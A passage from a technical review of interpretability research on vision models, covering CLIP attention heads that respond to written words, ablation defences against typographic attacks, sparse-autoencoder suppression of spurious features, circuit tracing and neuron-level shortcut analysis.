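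To find the heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on it. With $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}(x)$ for the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to patch $i$ of image $x$, the score is

$$T^{\ell,h} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}(x)}.$$

In ViT-B, the few heads more than two standard deviations above the mean were all in the second half. The highest was head 5 in layer 6, counted from 0 (relative depth 0.58). The class token attends more to the patches through this head when the picture contains text, and more to itself otherwise. Ordinary photographs that activated the head strongly often had a watermark or copyright tag.

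The researchers used this score only to order the candidates for ablation:

1. Rank all heads by $T^{\ell,h}$ and start with the highest.
2. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero, leave the patch tokens alone, and run the rest of the network.
3. Skip the head if removing it does not raise accuracy on the pictures with misleading words.
4. Otherwise keep it switched off, unless accuracy on ordinary pictures would then be a full point below the original model's. In that case, stop.
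5. Stop also after ten skipped heads in a row.

This produced sets of 8 to 29 heads. The paper gives their share of all heads as 4.5% to 10.1%, but its totals are based on 12 heads per layer at every model size. The larger models have 16 per layer, which would make the range 3.4% to 7.6%, unless the search left some heads out.

### A method without labels or training

The search above needs labelled pictures and tests heads one at a time. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a score that can be computed in under a minute from 1,280 unlabelled photographs. Liu, Ye and colleagues print random words in a strip along one edge of each photograph, so they know which patches contain text.

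Let $x_i$ be the vector that token $i$ supplies to a head, and let $o = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$ be the head's output at the class token. The researchers draw a random direction $u$ and ask how the output along $u$ would change if the head attended slightly more to token $i$. Differentiating with respect to the attention score before normalisation gives

$$g_i(u) = \alpha_i \,\langle x_i - o,\, u\rangle.$$

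A patch therefore gets a high value only if the head already attends to it and the patch lies further along $u$ than the head's average. With $m_{\text{text}}(u)$ for the average of the positive values over the text patches, counting negative ones as zero, and $m_{\text{other}}(u)$ for the same average over the remaining patches, the *normalised text attribution score* is

$$\mathrm{nTAS}(u) = \frac{m_{\text{text}}(u)}{m_{\text{text}}(u) + m_{\text{other}}(u)}.$$

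If text patches average 0.03 and the others 0.01, the score is 0.75. The researchers average this score over images and random directions, using 16 directions for each dimension of the head. By default, they select every head whose average score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's mean. In each selected head, they make the class token attend only to itself, so it receives nothing from the patches through that head.

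They describe the random directions as stand-ins for concepts, some of which will happen to line up with written words. The average over directions can be interpreted more simply, because projecting a vector onto random Gaussian directions gives values whose typical size is proportional to the vector's length. The averaged score therefore depends mainly on $\alpha_i \lVert x_i - o\rVert$, the attention a patch receives times how unusual its content is for that head. This is approximate, because the method takes the ratio before averaging. A high score means that the head collects something distinctive from the text patches, which might be the word or just the presence of lettering.

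A follow-up by the same team, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), supports the second possibility. The team trained a sparse dictionary for each head and computed the score for the dictionary's features instead of random directions. When they replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and changed moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The selected heads evidently respond to the look of writing. In ViT-B/16, even ranking the heads with a blank border worked about as well as ranking them with real words, so some of its "text heads" may just attend to edges.

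### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

The next table gives accuracy in percent before and after switching off the selected heads. RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures of objects with misleading words, and ImageNet-100 has ordinary photographs. Starting accuracy differs slightly because the two teams used different setups.

| Model | RTA-100, Hufe and colleagues | RTA-100, Liu and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Hufe and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Liu and colleagues |
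|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 56.3 → 68.7 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 74.8 → 74.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 54.6 → 68.9 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 80.0 → 79.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 53.4 → 76.2 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 83.8 → 82.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 50.3 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 83.8 → 83.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 61.0 → 75.7 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 85.3 → 84.6 |

The training-free method also made the models classify fewer pictures by the written word. For CLIP ViT-H/14, the share on RTA-100 fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. Across the five models, 13% to 23% of answers still matched the written word.

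It is less clear which method is better. Liu and colleagues report a higher average for their method than for Dyslexify, but their two papers give different results for their own runs of Dyslexify. For ViT-g/14 on RTA-100, one paper reports 67.0% and the other 59.9%.

The follow-up also tests random heads, a control that most of the background experiments lack. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the selected set, and switched them off in the same way. On ImageNet-100 pictures with added words, switching off the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, while switching off the selected heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3. The selected heads gave a larger gain than the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. On ordinary photographs, switching off random sets lowered accuracy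 by 3.9 to 11.6 points, compared with at most 3.3 for the selected heads. The choice of heads clearly matters, and the selected ones carry little that CLIP needs to recognise objects.

Misleading text also affected a medical model that Hufe and colleagues tested, a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. Its accuracy on one melanoma dataset fell from 84.1% to 62.1% when the pictures contained misleading words. Switching off its text heads raised accuracy on those pictures to 81.4%, while accuracy on the unmarked pictures stayed about the same, at 84.4%.

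### Depth across model sizes

Only Hufe and colleagues scored every layer, so only their results show much about how deep in the model these heads sit. Liu and colleagues searched just the last 20% of the layers. They also compared each head with others in its own layer, which tends to select a few heads from every layer searched, however little text information the layer carries. The table shows the layers they searched, derived from the 20% rule, and some of the text heads illustrated in the follow-up. Layers and heads are counted from 0.

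| Model | Layers searched | Relative depth | Examples of text heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 10–11 of 12 | 0.92–1.00 | L10H7, L10H8 (0.92) |
| ViT-L/14 | 20–23 of 24 | 0.88–1.00 | L23H13 (1.00) |
| ViT-H/14 | 26–31 of 32 | 0.84–1.00 | L28H0 (0.91), L29H14 (0.94) |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 39–47 of 48 | 0.83–1.00 | L41H6 (0.88) |

Head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, which ranked first by attention, falls outside this range. Liu and colleagues scored the whole second half of two models and found text heads spread fairly evenly through that half of ViT-B/16, but with a gap from layer 22 to layer 26 (0.72 to 0.84) in ViT-H/14. Text heads therefore occur from about the middle of the network onwards, and their distribution may change with model size.

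But switching off heads in only the last two layers of ViT-B/16 protected the model about as well as switching off a set chosen from all layers. The two sets may share their most important heads. Or information about the word may pass through several heads in sequence, so blocking it in the last layers is enough even if earlier heads help carry it there.

### What the models lose

A model that ignores writing will fail at tasks that require reading. Hufe and colleagues tested this by having CLIP choose the right word from a short list for pictures in IIIT5K, a collection of cropped pictures of single words. The table gives the results and an estimate of how much of the accuracy lost to misleading words the ablation recovered. The estimate is the accuracy gained by switching off heads divided by the accuracy gained in another of their experiments, in which a text detector found the writing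 and a filter blurred it before the picture was given to CLIP.

| Model | Heads switched off | Gain relative to blurring | Words read correctly, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 92% | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 88% | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 82% | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 67% | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 88% | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Every model got much worse at reading, as expected if these heads carry information about words. But the three largest models still chose the right word about half the time, so some of that information must reach the output through other parts of the model. The small drop in performance on ImageNet-100 doesn't reflect the loss in reading ability, because classifying its photographs rarely requires reading.

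Blurring did better than switching off heads at every size and barely affected ordinary accuracy, although it requires running a text detector on each new picture. As with backgrounds, a defence can work well without locating anything in the network. Defense-Prefix, for example, adds a learned token to the text prompt and leaves the image encoder unchanged. On a small set of objects with sticky notes, it raised ViT-L's accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8%, while Dyslexify reached 60.6%. Other defences suppress text features found with sparse autoencoders.

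In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues switched off a selected head only when its contribution to the class token was unusually large for a picture without text. For one way of selecting heads, this reduced the average drop on ordinary photographs from 1.0 point to 0.2, but gave up 2.2 of the 14.8 points gained on RTA-100. It probably does little to preserve CLIP's ability to read, since a street sign that the user wants CLIP to read would trigger the same heads. The researchers did not measure this loss of reading ability.

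### Are words more localised than backgrounds?

Some heads may well specialise in reading. Letters look unlike most objects, and recognising them takes detectors that have little other use, whereas a forest shares colours and textures with the animals in it. The small drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs when these heads are removed fits this idea. By contrast, removing ten location components from CLIP's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy by about ten points on each of the two easy Waterbirds groups, though some of the correct answers it lost had depended on the background.

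The case is weaker if "localised" means that few other heads carry the feature. Eight heads accounted for roughly 92% of the repairable damage from words in ViT-B, while the ten location components closed 78% of the background gap in a model of the same size. These percentages come from different tasks and different kinds of ablation, so the difference between them may mean little.

Switching off text heads has helped only a little in models that pass all their patch tokens to a language model, so the finding may depend partly on the class token. Liu and colleagues switched off these heads in the image encoders of several such models, then had the models answer questions about pictures containing misleading words. Accuracy rose by one to two points on average in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and hardly at all in InternVL3.5. In the follow-up's test of Gemma 3, random heads worked as well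 as the selected ones except on the hardest questions. Liu and colleagues also found that two training runs of their dictionaries selected different heads in InternVL's deeper layers, and suggest that this encoder has no localised circuit. But Hufe and colleagues point out that patch tokens can carry words to a language model directly, and removing heads that copy words to a class token would not stop that.

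The tools also make it easier to find heads that read words than heads that respond to backgrounds. A word occupies a few known patches, so a researcher can easily check which heads collect information from them, while a background surrounds the object and fills much of the picture. A fairer comparison would place a small area of water or forest beside the object, at the same size and position as the text, and use the same score to select heads for it.

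## Sparse features and the case for the middle layers

An attention head can carry several features at once, as L23H4 does with gender and other facts about people, so removing the head deletes more than the shortcut. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a layer's activations into smaller units. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP model and report that suppressing spurious features works best in the middle layers. Their results support a weaker claim, because the best layers were at relative depths of 0.67 to 0.83 for hair colour but 0.25 to 0.50 for backgrounds, and some differences between layers amount to a few photographs.

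### Training an SAE and suppressing a feature

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at each of the 12 layers of a ViT-B/32. For a token $x$ of 768 numbers, the SAE computes 49,152 feature activations $f_j(x)$, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild the token:

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $n_j$ of length 1, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the token that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training adjusts the SAE, but not CLIP, to minimise

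$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every token over thousands of features that would be no easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers also trained Top-K SAEs, which drop this penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

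To suppress a set of features $F$, the experimenter subtracts their share from each token,

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in F} f_j(x)\, n_j,$$

and runs the remaining layers on the result. This version leaves the error in place, so faults in the reconstruction don't affect the answer. The paper doesn't spell out that step, but suppressing random features usually left accuracy exactly where it was, which would be unlikely if the error had been dropped.

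These features are less sparse than those in the language model GPT-2. A patch token typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a GPT-2 token. The class token activated few features in early layers and many from about layer 6 or 7 onward, counting from 0 (relative depth 0.58 to 0.67).

### How well single features steer CLIP

Joseph and colleagues first asked how precisely a feature can change CLIP's output. They had CLIP spread its probability over a vocabulary of 5,000 words, set one feature to a high value on all patches, and compared the probabilities before and after. Their steerability score is, in effect,

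$$S_f = \sum_{w} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \big(\tilde P_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2,$$

where $P_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ for image $i$ and $\tilde P_i(w)$ is the probability after the change. If a feature moves nearly all the probability onto $n$ words equally, the score is about $1/n$. A "dragon" feature came close to 1.

In layer 11 (1.00), 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features scored above 0.10, and about 100 were perfectly steerable. The researchers give 10% to 15% as typical of the deeper layers. When they sampled a quarter of the layer's features and a quarter of its neurons, the features could reach about 550 of the words and the neurons about 50. This comparison favors the SAE, however, because the sample included 64 times as many features as neurons (a quarter of 49,152 versus a quarter of 768).

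A feature can be highly steerable without being a shortcut. The steerability test pushes activations far beyond their normal values, so it measures how much a feature could change the output, while suppression measures its existing effect.

### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds, layer by layer

The researchers tested suppression on Waterbirds and on CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits. In their CelebA task, CLIP had to tell men from women, and blond hair was the spurious feature. To choose features in layer $\ell$, they split the training images into those with the spurious feature ($D_A$) and those without it ($D_{\bar A}$), and selected

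$$F^\ell = \big\{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{D_A}[f_j^\ell] > \mathbb{E}_{D_{\bar A}}[f_j^\ell] + \tau \,\big\}.$$

They tried many values of the threshold $\tau$ on validation images. Under a strict rule, they chose the value that did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed losses of up to 4% in the other groups.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent. Each cell shows the best result from up to five SAEs.

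| Layer | Relative depth | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 77.8 | 77.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 79.4 | 82.8 | **24.6** | 24.6 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.7 | **36.6** |
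| 6 | 0.58 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| 7 | 0.67 | **81.1** | 84.4 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| 8 | 0.75 | **81.1** | 85.6 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 79.4 | **86.7** | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 22.4 | 23.8 |

Suppressing the chosen features had a larger effect than suppressing random ones, which never moved worst-group accuracy by more than about a point. Applying the same selection rule to CLIP's own neurons changed nothing on Waterbirds and raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to at most 80.6%.

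The evidence about depth is weaker. All the CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 portraits, so the strict gain in layers 7 and 8 is six portraits, and layer 11 is one portrait behind. The relaxed results differ more between layers, with 156 correct portraits in layer 9 and 150 in layer 11. But layers 4 to 6, which are the middle of the network, are among the worst. Choosing the best SAE for each layer by its test results also adds noise.

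On Waterbirds, the relaxed results peak clearly in the first half of the network and return almost to their starting point by layer 9. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as land and water are easiest to separate early, before later layers mix them with other features, while local features such as blond hair are easier to separate later. The two peaks fit this explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

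It is also doubtful that the Waterbirds gain came from removing the background. The worst group appears to be the 642 waterbirds on land in the standard test set of 5,794 images, since the reported percentages fit a group of that size. Suppression in layer 5 corrected 91 of them, but overall accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 70.1%, or about 73 images, so the other groups together lost about 18. Reducing the background's influence should also have helped the 2,255 landbirds on water. The result is equally consistent with the edit removing only land features or making CLIP answer "waterbird" more often. Accuracy for each group would settle this, but the paper gives only the overall and worst-group figures.

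The abstract also lists misleading written words among the tasks that support the case for the middle layers, but the researchers tested that task only in the last layer (relative depth 1.00). When they suppressed 495 features, about 1% of the total, accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 54% to 79% on another set of objects with misleading labels. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Suppression can therefore work in the last layer, but the results don't allow a comparison with earlier layers.

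Background information can also be removed from the encoder's final output. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's final image vector into learned concepts, and removing the background concepts improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. The near-zero gain that Joseph and colleagues found at layer 11 is therefore probably due more to their SAEs or their selection rule than to any general obstacle to removing backgrounds at that depth.

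### Earlier features can act through late heads

A peak in the middle layers need not contradict the late background heads, because the two kinds of experiment measure different effects. Write $g$ for everything CLIP does after layer $\ell$, so that the image vector is $g(x_\ell)$. Suppressing feature $j$ changes it by

$$g(x_\ell) - g\big(x_\ell - f_j n_j\big),$$

which includes the response of every later head and MLP, whereas a direct effect leaves that response out. If a head in layer 10 passes on a forest feature from layer 5, suppressing the feature and removing the head interrupt the same path at two places.

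Gandelsman and colleagues measured the last part of such a path in a ViT-B/32 and found that neurons in layers 8 to 10 act through attention heads in layers 9 to 11. The best layers for hair colour, 7 to 9, are at or just before those neurons. The best layers for backgrounds are further from the output, so background features would have to pass through more processing to reach it.

That processing also makes the result of an early edit harder to predict. When Gandelsman and colleagues traced the effect of neurons in layer 9 (0.83) only through later heads, a single direction per neuron explained 48.2% of the variation in that effect, compared with 11.0% when they let all later layers respond. A middle-layer feature may therefore have a clear meaning and still push the output in different directions for different images.

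A fair comparison of the two approaches would use the same CLIP model and prompts, and would choose the layer using different images from those used to report accuracy. It would compare edits that lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by the same amount, since a larger edit can produce a larger gain at any depth. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control.

The most informative test would combine the two edits. After suppressing a forest feature in layer 5 and rerunning the network, the experimenter would put the late background heads' original contributions back into the final sum. If suppression had raised worst-group accuracy from 22% to 37% and restoring these contributions brought it back to 22%, the feature must have acted through those heads. If accuracy stayed at 37%, the feature must have reached the output by another route.

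### Annotated features in three vision transformers

Kim and colleagues studied how features change with depth in three Base-size models: a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained Top-K SAEs on the residual stream and described 200 features per layer by hand, based on the patches and images that most activated each feature. Their total of 6,600 features implies 11 layers per model, numbered 0 to 10, so they seem to have left out the last layer's output.

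In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 volunteers without experience in the field rated SAE features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, which are hard to recognise from example images. So some of the layers that Joseph and colleagues recommend editing are those where a person would find it hardest to check what an edit removes.

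The types of feature changed from layer to layer in a similar order in all three models. Early layers mostly had features for colours and lines within a patch. One feature in layer 0 (0.08) detected L-shaped corners but failed when a corner fell across two patches. Later layers had more features for objects and their parts. In the ViT trained on labels, a feature in layer 5 (0.50) responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

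Some features also separated background from object well before the last layers. In CLIP, a feature in layer 4 (0.42) responded to background at the bottom of the image. It drew on two features in layer 3 (0.33), one for the bottom of the image and one for objects. DINOv2 had a feature in layer 4 for background at the top and bottom. These features mark where the background is, but they may not distinguish forest from water, which a Waterbirds shortcut must do. Still, they are evidence that CLIP begins to represent the background separately from objects long before the late heads write it to the class token.

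### Tracing a class back through the layers

Kim and colleagues then linked features across layers in what they call a *residual replacement model*. It replaces the residual stream at each layer with that layer's SAE features, averaged over all tokens, plus an error term. The importance of the link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

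where $m$ is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes and $u'$ is the feature's median activation. The formula estimates how much $m$ would change through $d$ if $u$ returned to its usual value. To find a *circuit*, the set of features that produces a prediction, the researchers work backwards:

1. Select the $k$ features in the last analysed layer that matter most for the class.
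2. In the layer before, select the $k$ features with the most important links to those already selected.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained green-colour features in layers 0 to 5 (0.08 to 0.50), a round-shape feature in layer 6 (0.58) and a feature for round fruit in layer 8 (0.75). A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9 (0.83).

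The researchers checked the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. The circuits preserved 94.1% of the class score in the ViT trained on labels, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP when everything outside them was replaced by typical values, compared with 27% to 30% for random features. These figures are averages over circuits of many sizes, some very large, so they don't show that three features per layer are enough. In another test, ablating a circuit's features in one layer lowered the activation of its later features by about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% in random circuits. Late features therefore evidently depend on earlier ones, which direct effects don't capture.

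Kim and colleagues tested the method on spurious features in the ViT trained on labels, using seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, such as the graffiti often found on freight cars. For each class, they used one picture to build a circuit with three features per layer, found the spurious feature by eye, and ablated it. In the freight-car circuit, features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9 (0.83) fed a freight-car feature in layer 10 (0.92), so they ablated the graffiti feature.

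The evaluation measured how well the class score separated pictures of the real class from pictures with only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. On this measure, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The average over the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917, so one feature found in one picture achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

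All seven ablated features were in layer 9, including bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas and water jets for fireboats. This matches the best layer for hair colour in CLIP under the relaxed rule. But Kim and colleagues don't report ablating features in other layers, so their experiment can't show that layer 9 is the best place to intervene. Layer 9 may simply be where a person can most easily tell a graffiti feature from a freight-car feature, just before the network combines the parts into a class. Kim and colleagues also don't report ablating random features for this test.

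### Contributions between layers

A *cross-layer transcoder* also connects different depths, but it imitates the network's MLPs. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such models on CLIP. With $z_i$ for the sparse features computed from the input to the MLP in layer $i$, the transcoder estimates the MLP's output in layer $j$ as

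$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W^{i \to j}.$$

Each term gives the share of layer $j$'s output that features from layer $i$ can account for. For patch tokens, most of the explained output came from the layer's own features, whereas for the class token it came from features spread over many earlier layers.

The researchers tested these shares in the last layer of a ViT-B/32. On 100 ImageNet classes, dropping the layer with the largest share lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four with the largest shares preserved it. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 61.3% with the full transcoder, 59.7% without the top layer, and 60.0% with only the top four.

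The drop on ImageNet may overstate how much image information the top layer supplies, because Chatzoudis and colleagues used zero ablation, which also removes the near-constant direct contribution that Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP's MLPs. The shares come from a model trained to predict later MLP outputs, so credit for an early layer may mean only that its features correlate with what a later layer computes.

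Chatzoudis and colleagues tested depth more directly by replacing the MLPs' outputs with the transcoder's estimates. Replacing them for the class token in all 12 layers gave 80.9% accuracy on the ImageNet classes, compared with 80.4% for unedited CLIP. Replacing them for all tokens lowered accuracy to 68.9%, but accuracy stayed at 80.4% when the replacement started at layer 7 (0.67). Errors introduced into patch tokens in the early layers evidently affect the answer, even though those layers contribute little directly to the output. The experiment can't show which early features matter for a shortcut, because it did not test a spurious feature and the transcoder leaves out attention.

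### Errors, mixed features and the need for labels

An SAE can be used to locate only the information it reconstructs. Joseph and colleagues' Top-K SAEs with 64 active features explained 68% to 70% of the variance in layers 2, 3 and 5, but 81% to 83% in layers 8 to 10. Suppressing SAE features doesn't remove background information in the unexplained part, so a layer may look unimportant because its SAE reconstructs it poorly. Their check on whether reconstruction preserves CLIP's predictions doesn't help assess the SAEs, because the loss is 6.762 in every layer with or without reconstruction, close to the 6.908 expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Kim and colleagues' SAEs left less than 15% of the variance unexplained in each layer, but the error term, which contains what the SAE fails to reconstruct, still seemed important in their Granny Smith circuit between layers 8 and 9.

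The selection rule can also mistakenly select features of the bird as background features. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with land. A feature for webbed feet would be more active on average in pictures with water, so the rule could select it. Comparing pictures of the same class on different backgrounds would avoid this. Tuning the threshold for worst-group accuracy helps only partly, because removing a feature that mixes bird and background can improve accuracy on one group while discarding information about the bird.

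The rule also doesn't check whether an active feature influences the answer. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) estimate that influence in CLIP's last layer by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the image-text match. Deleting features in order of estimated influence lowered the match faster than deleting them in order of their directions' alignment with the text alone. Using this method, they found hundreds of unexpected features, many tied to written words, ambiguous class names or dataset artefacts. Applying it at every layer would give a better comparison of the layers than average activations do.

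Training an SAE requires no labels, but Joseph and colleagues needed labels to find features that follow the background and to choose the threshold by group accuracy. Kim and colleagues needed only one picture per class, but the classes had to be already known to have a shortcut, and a person had to recognise it. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) trains its SAE on faces without labels for gender, race or age, though someone still has to decide which social attributes count as biases.

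The chosen features may also differ if the SAE is retrained. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect on the output in only 12% to 70% of matched feature pairs, depending on the layer and the SAE's size. A result based on one SAE's "forest" feature therefore needs repeating with a newly trained SAE before it is treated as a fact about the network.

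## Neurons and attention maps in vision transformers and ResNets

Single neurons are easier to search for a shortcut than SAE features, because they need no extra training and exist in every kind of network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined the last hidden layer of ResNets and vision transformers. They found neurons that respond mainly to the spurious feature in a ResNet-18, but no clear set of them in a ViT-B/16. Retraining only the final classifier, which leaves every neuron unchanged, still made both networks much more accurate where the shortcut fails. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut without having an identifiable neuron for it, and a network that has such neurons can rely on them less without losing them.

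### Coloured patches in skin images

Le and colleagues fine-tuned five networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on two datasets: Waterbirds and a set of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), in which the network must tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Of the 11,840 benign training pictures, 5,526 show a coloured patch on the patient's skin. None of the 1,571 malignant pictures do, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". To test this, the researchers inserted patches into 821 pictures of malignant lesions.

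The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Skin images, average | Skin images, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83 | 46 | 84 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 | 88 | 63 | 83 | 22 |
| ResNeXt | 89 | 70 | 86 | 42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 65 | 83 | 16 |
| DeiT | 88 | 66 | 83 | 12 |

Among the skin images, ResNet-18 does worst on malignant lesions with a patch, and the other models presumably do too. ViT-B/16 misclassified 84% of its worst group, although its average accuracy was about the same as the ResNets'.

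The researchers also varied the strength of the correlation in Waterbirds while keeping the size of the training set fixed. When half of each class was on the unusual background, ResNet-18 recognised 84% of waterbirds on land. It recognised 46% when the share was the standard 5%, and 22% when it was zero. A network that used only the background would have scored zero in the last case, so ResNet-18 had still learned something about the birds.

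### Scoring a neuron by its heatmap

To find neurons that respond to the spurious feature, Le and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw a heatmap of the image regions behind a chosen output. For neuron $i$ and image $j$, they kept only the strongest part of the heatmap, which gives a map $b_{ij}$ of ones and zeros. A second map, $m_j$, marks the spurious region, which is the coloured patch or the background. The *neuron spurious score* is the share of the heatmap that falls on the spurious region, averaged over $N$ images:

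$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}.$$

The inner sums run over pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The researchers used 50 random training images.

Suppose 30 of the 40 pixels in a neuron's heatmap fall on the patch in one picture, which gives 0.75. In a second picture, 5 of 50 do, which gives 0.10. In a third, no pixel passes the threshold, and the paper counts this as 0. The neuron's score is the average, (0.75 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.28, even though most of its heatmap fell on the patch in the first picture.

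In ResNet-18, neuron scores on the skin images ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and those below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion. Many scored in between and highlighted one or the other depending on the picture. The same researchers had earlier described such a neuron in a ResNet-50 in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023). It highlighted the patch when there was one and the centre of the lesion otherwise.

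ViT-B/16 averaged 0.23 on skin images and 0.14 on Waterbirds, much lower than ResNet-18's 0.40 and 0.45. The ViT may still have as many neurons that depend on the shortcut, because the score also depends on how spread out each neuron's heatmap is. In a ResNet, each neuron in the last hidden layer is the average of one feature map over all positions, so it has a natural heatmap. In a standard ViT, the corresponding neuron is one coordinate of the class token, which combines information from the whole image. Le and colleagues observed that the ViT's heatmaps were more spread out and suspect attention is the cause. If the coloured patch covers 10% of a picture, a heatmap spread evenly over the picture scores only 0.10, even if the neuron's value depends entirely on the patch.

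Evenly spread heatmaps can't explain the low average of 0.14 on Waterbirds. If the background covers 70% of a picture, an evenly spread heatmap would score 0.70. The low average means either that most heatmaps lie on the bird or that many are empty after thresholding, and the paper doesn't report how many are empty. A heatmap on the bird is weak evidence that a neuron ignores the background, because the ViT got 35% of its worst group wrong and the tokens on the bird can also carry background information to the neuron.

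The score can also be too low in a ResNet. Le and colleagues show a neuron whose heatmap lies just outside the coloured patch, apparently because the neuron responds to the patch's edge.

A plot of the last hidden layer suggests that the ViT represents the spurious feature strongly even though no neuron stands out. In the ViT's plot, images with the same spurious feature lay close together whatever their class, whereas ResNet-18 separated the classes and then split each by the spurious feature. But the plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and probably exaggerate how mixed the ViT's classes are. The ViT's linear classifier reached nearly 99% accuracy on the same training images, which would be impossible if the classes really overlapped.

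### Deleting neurons and retraining the classifier

Le and colleagues disconnected every ResNet-18 neuron with a score above 0.7 from the classifier. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%. If those neurons carried most of the shortcut, disconnecting them should have corrected most of the errors. The paper reports no control with random neurons.

*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) worked much better. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

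1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
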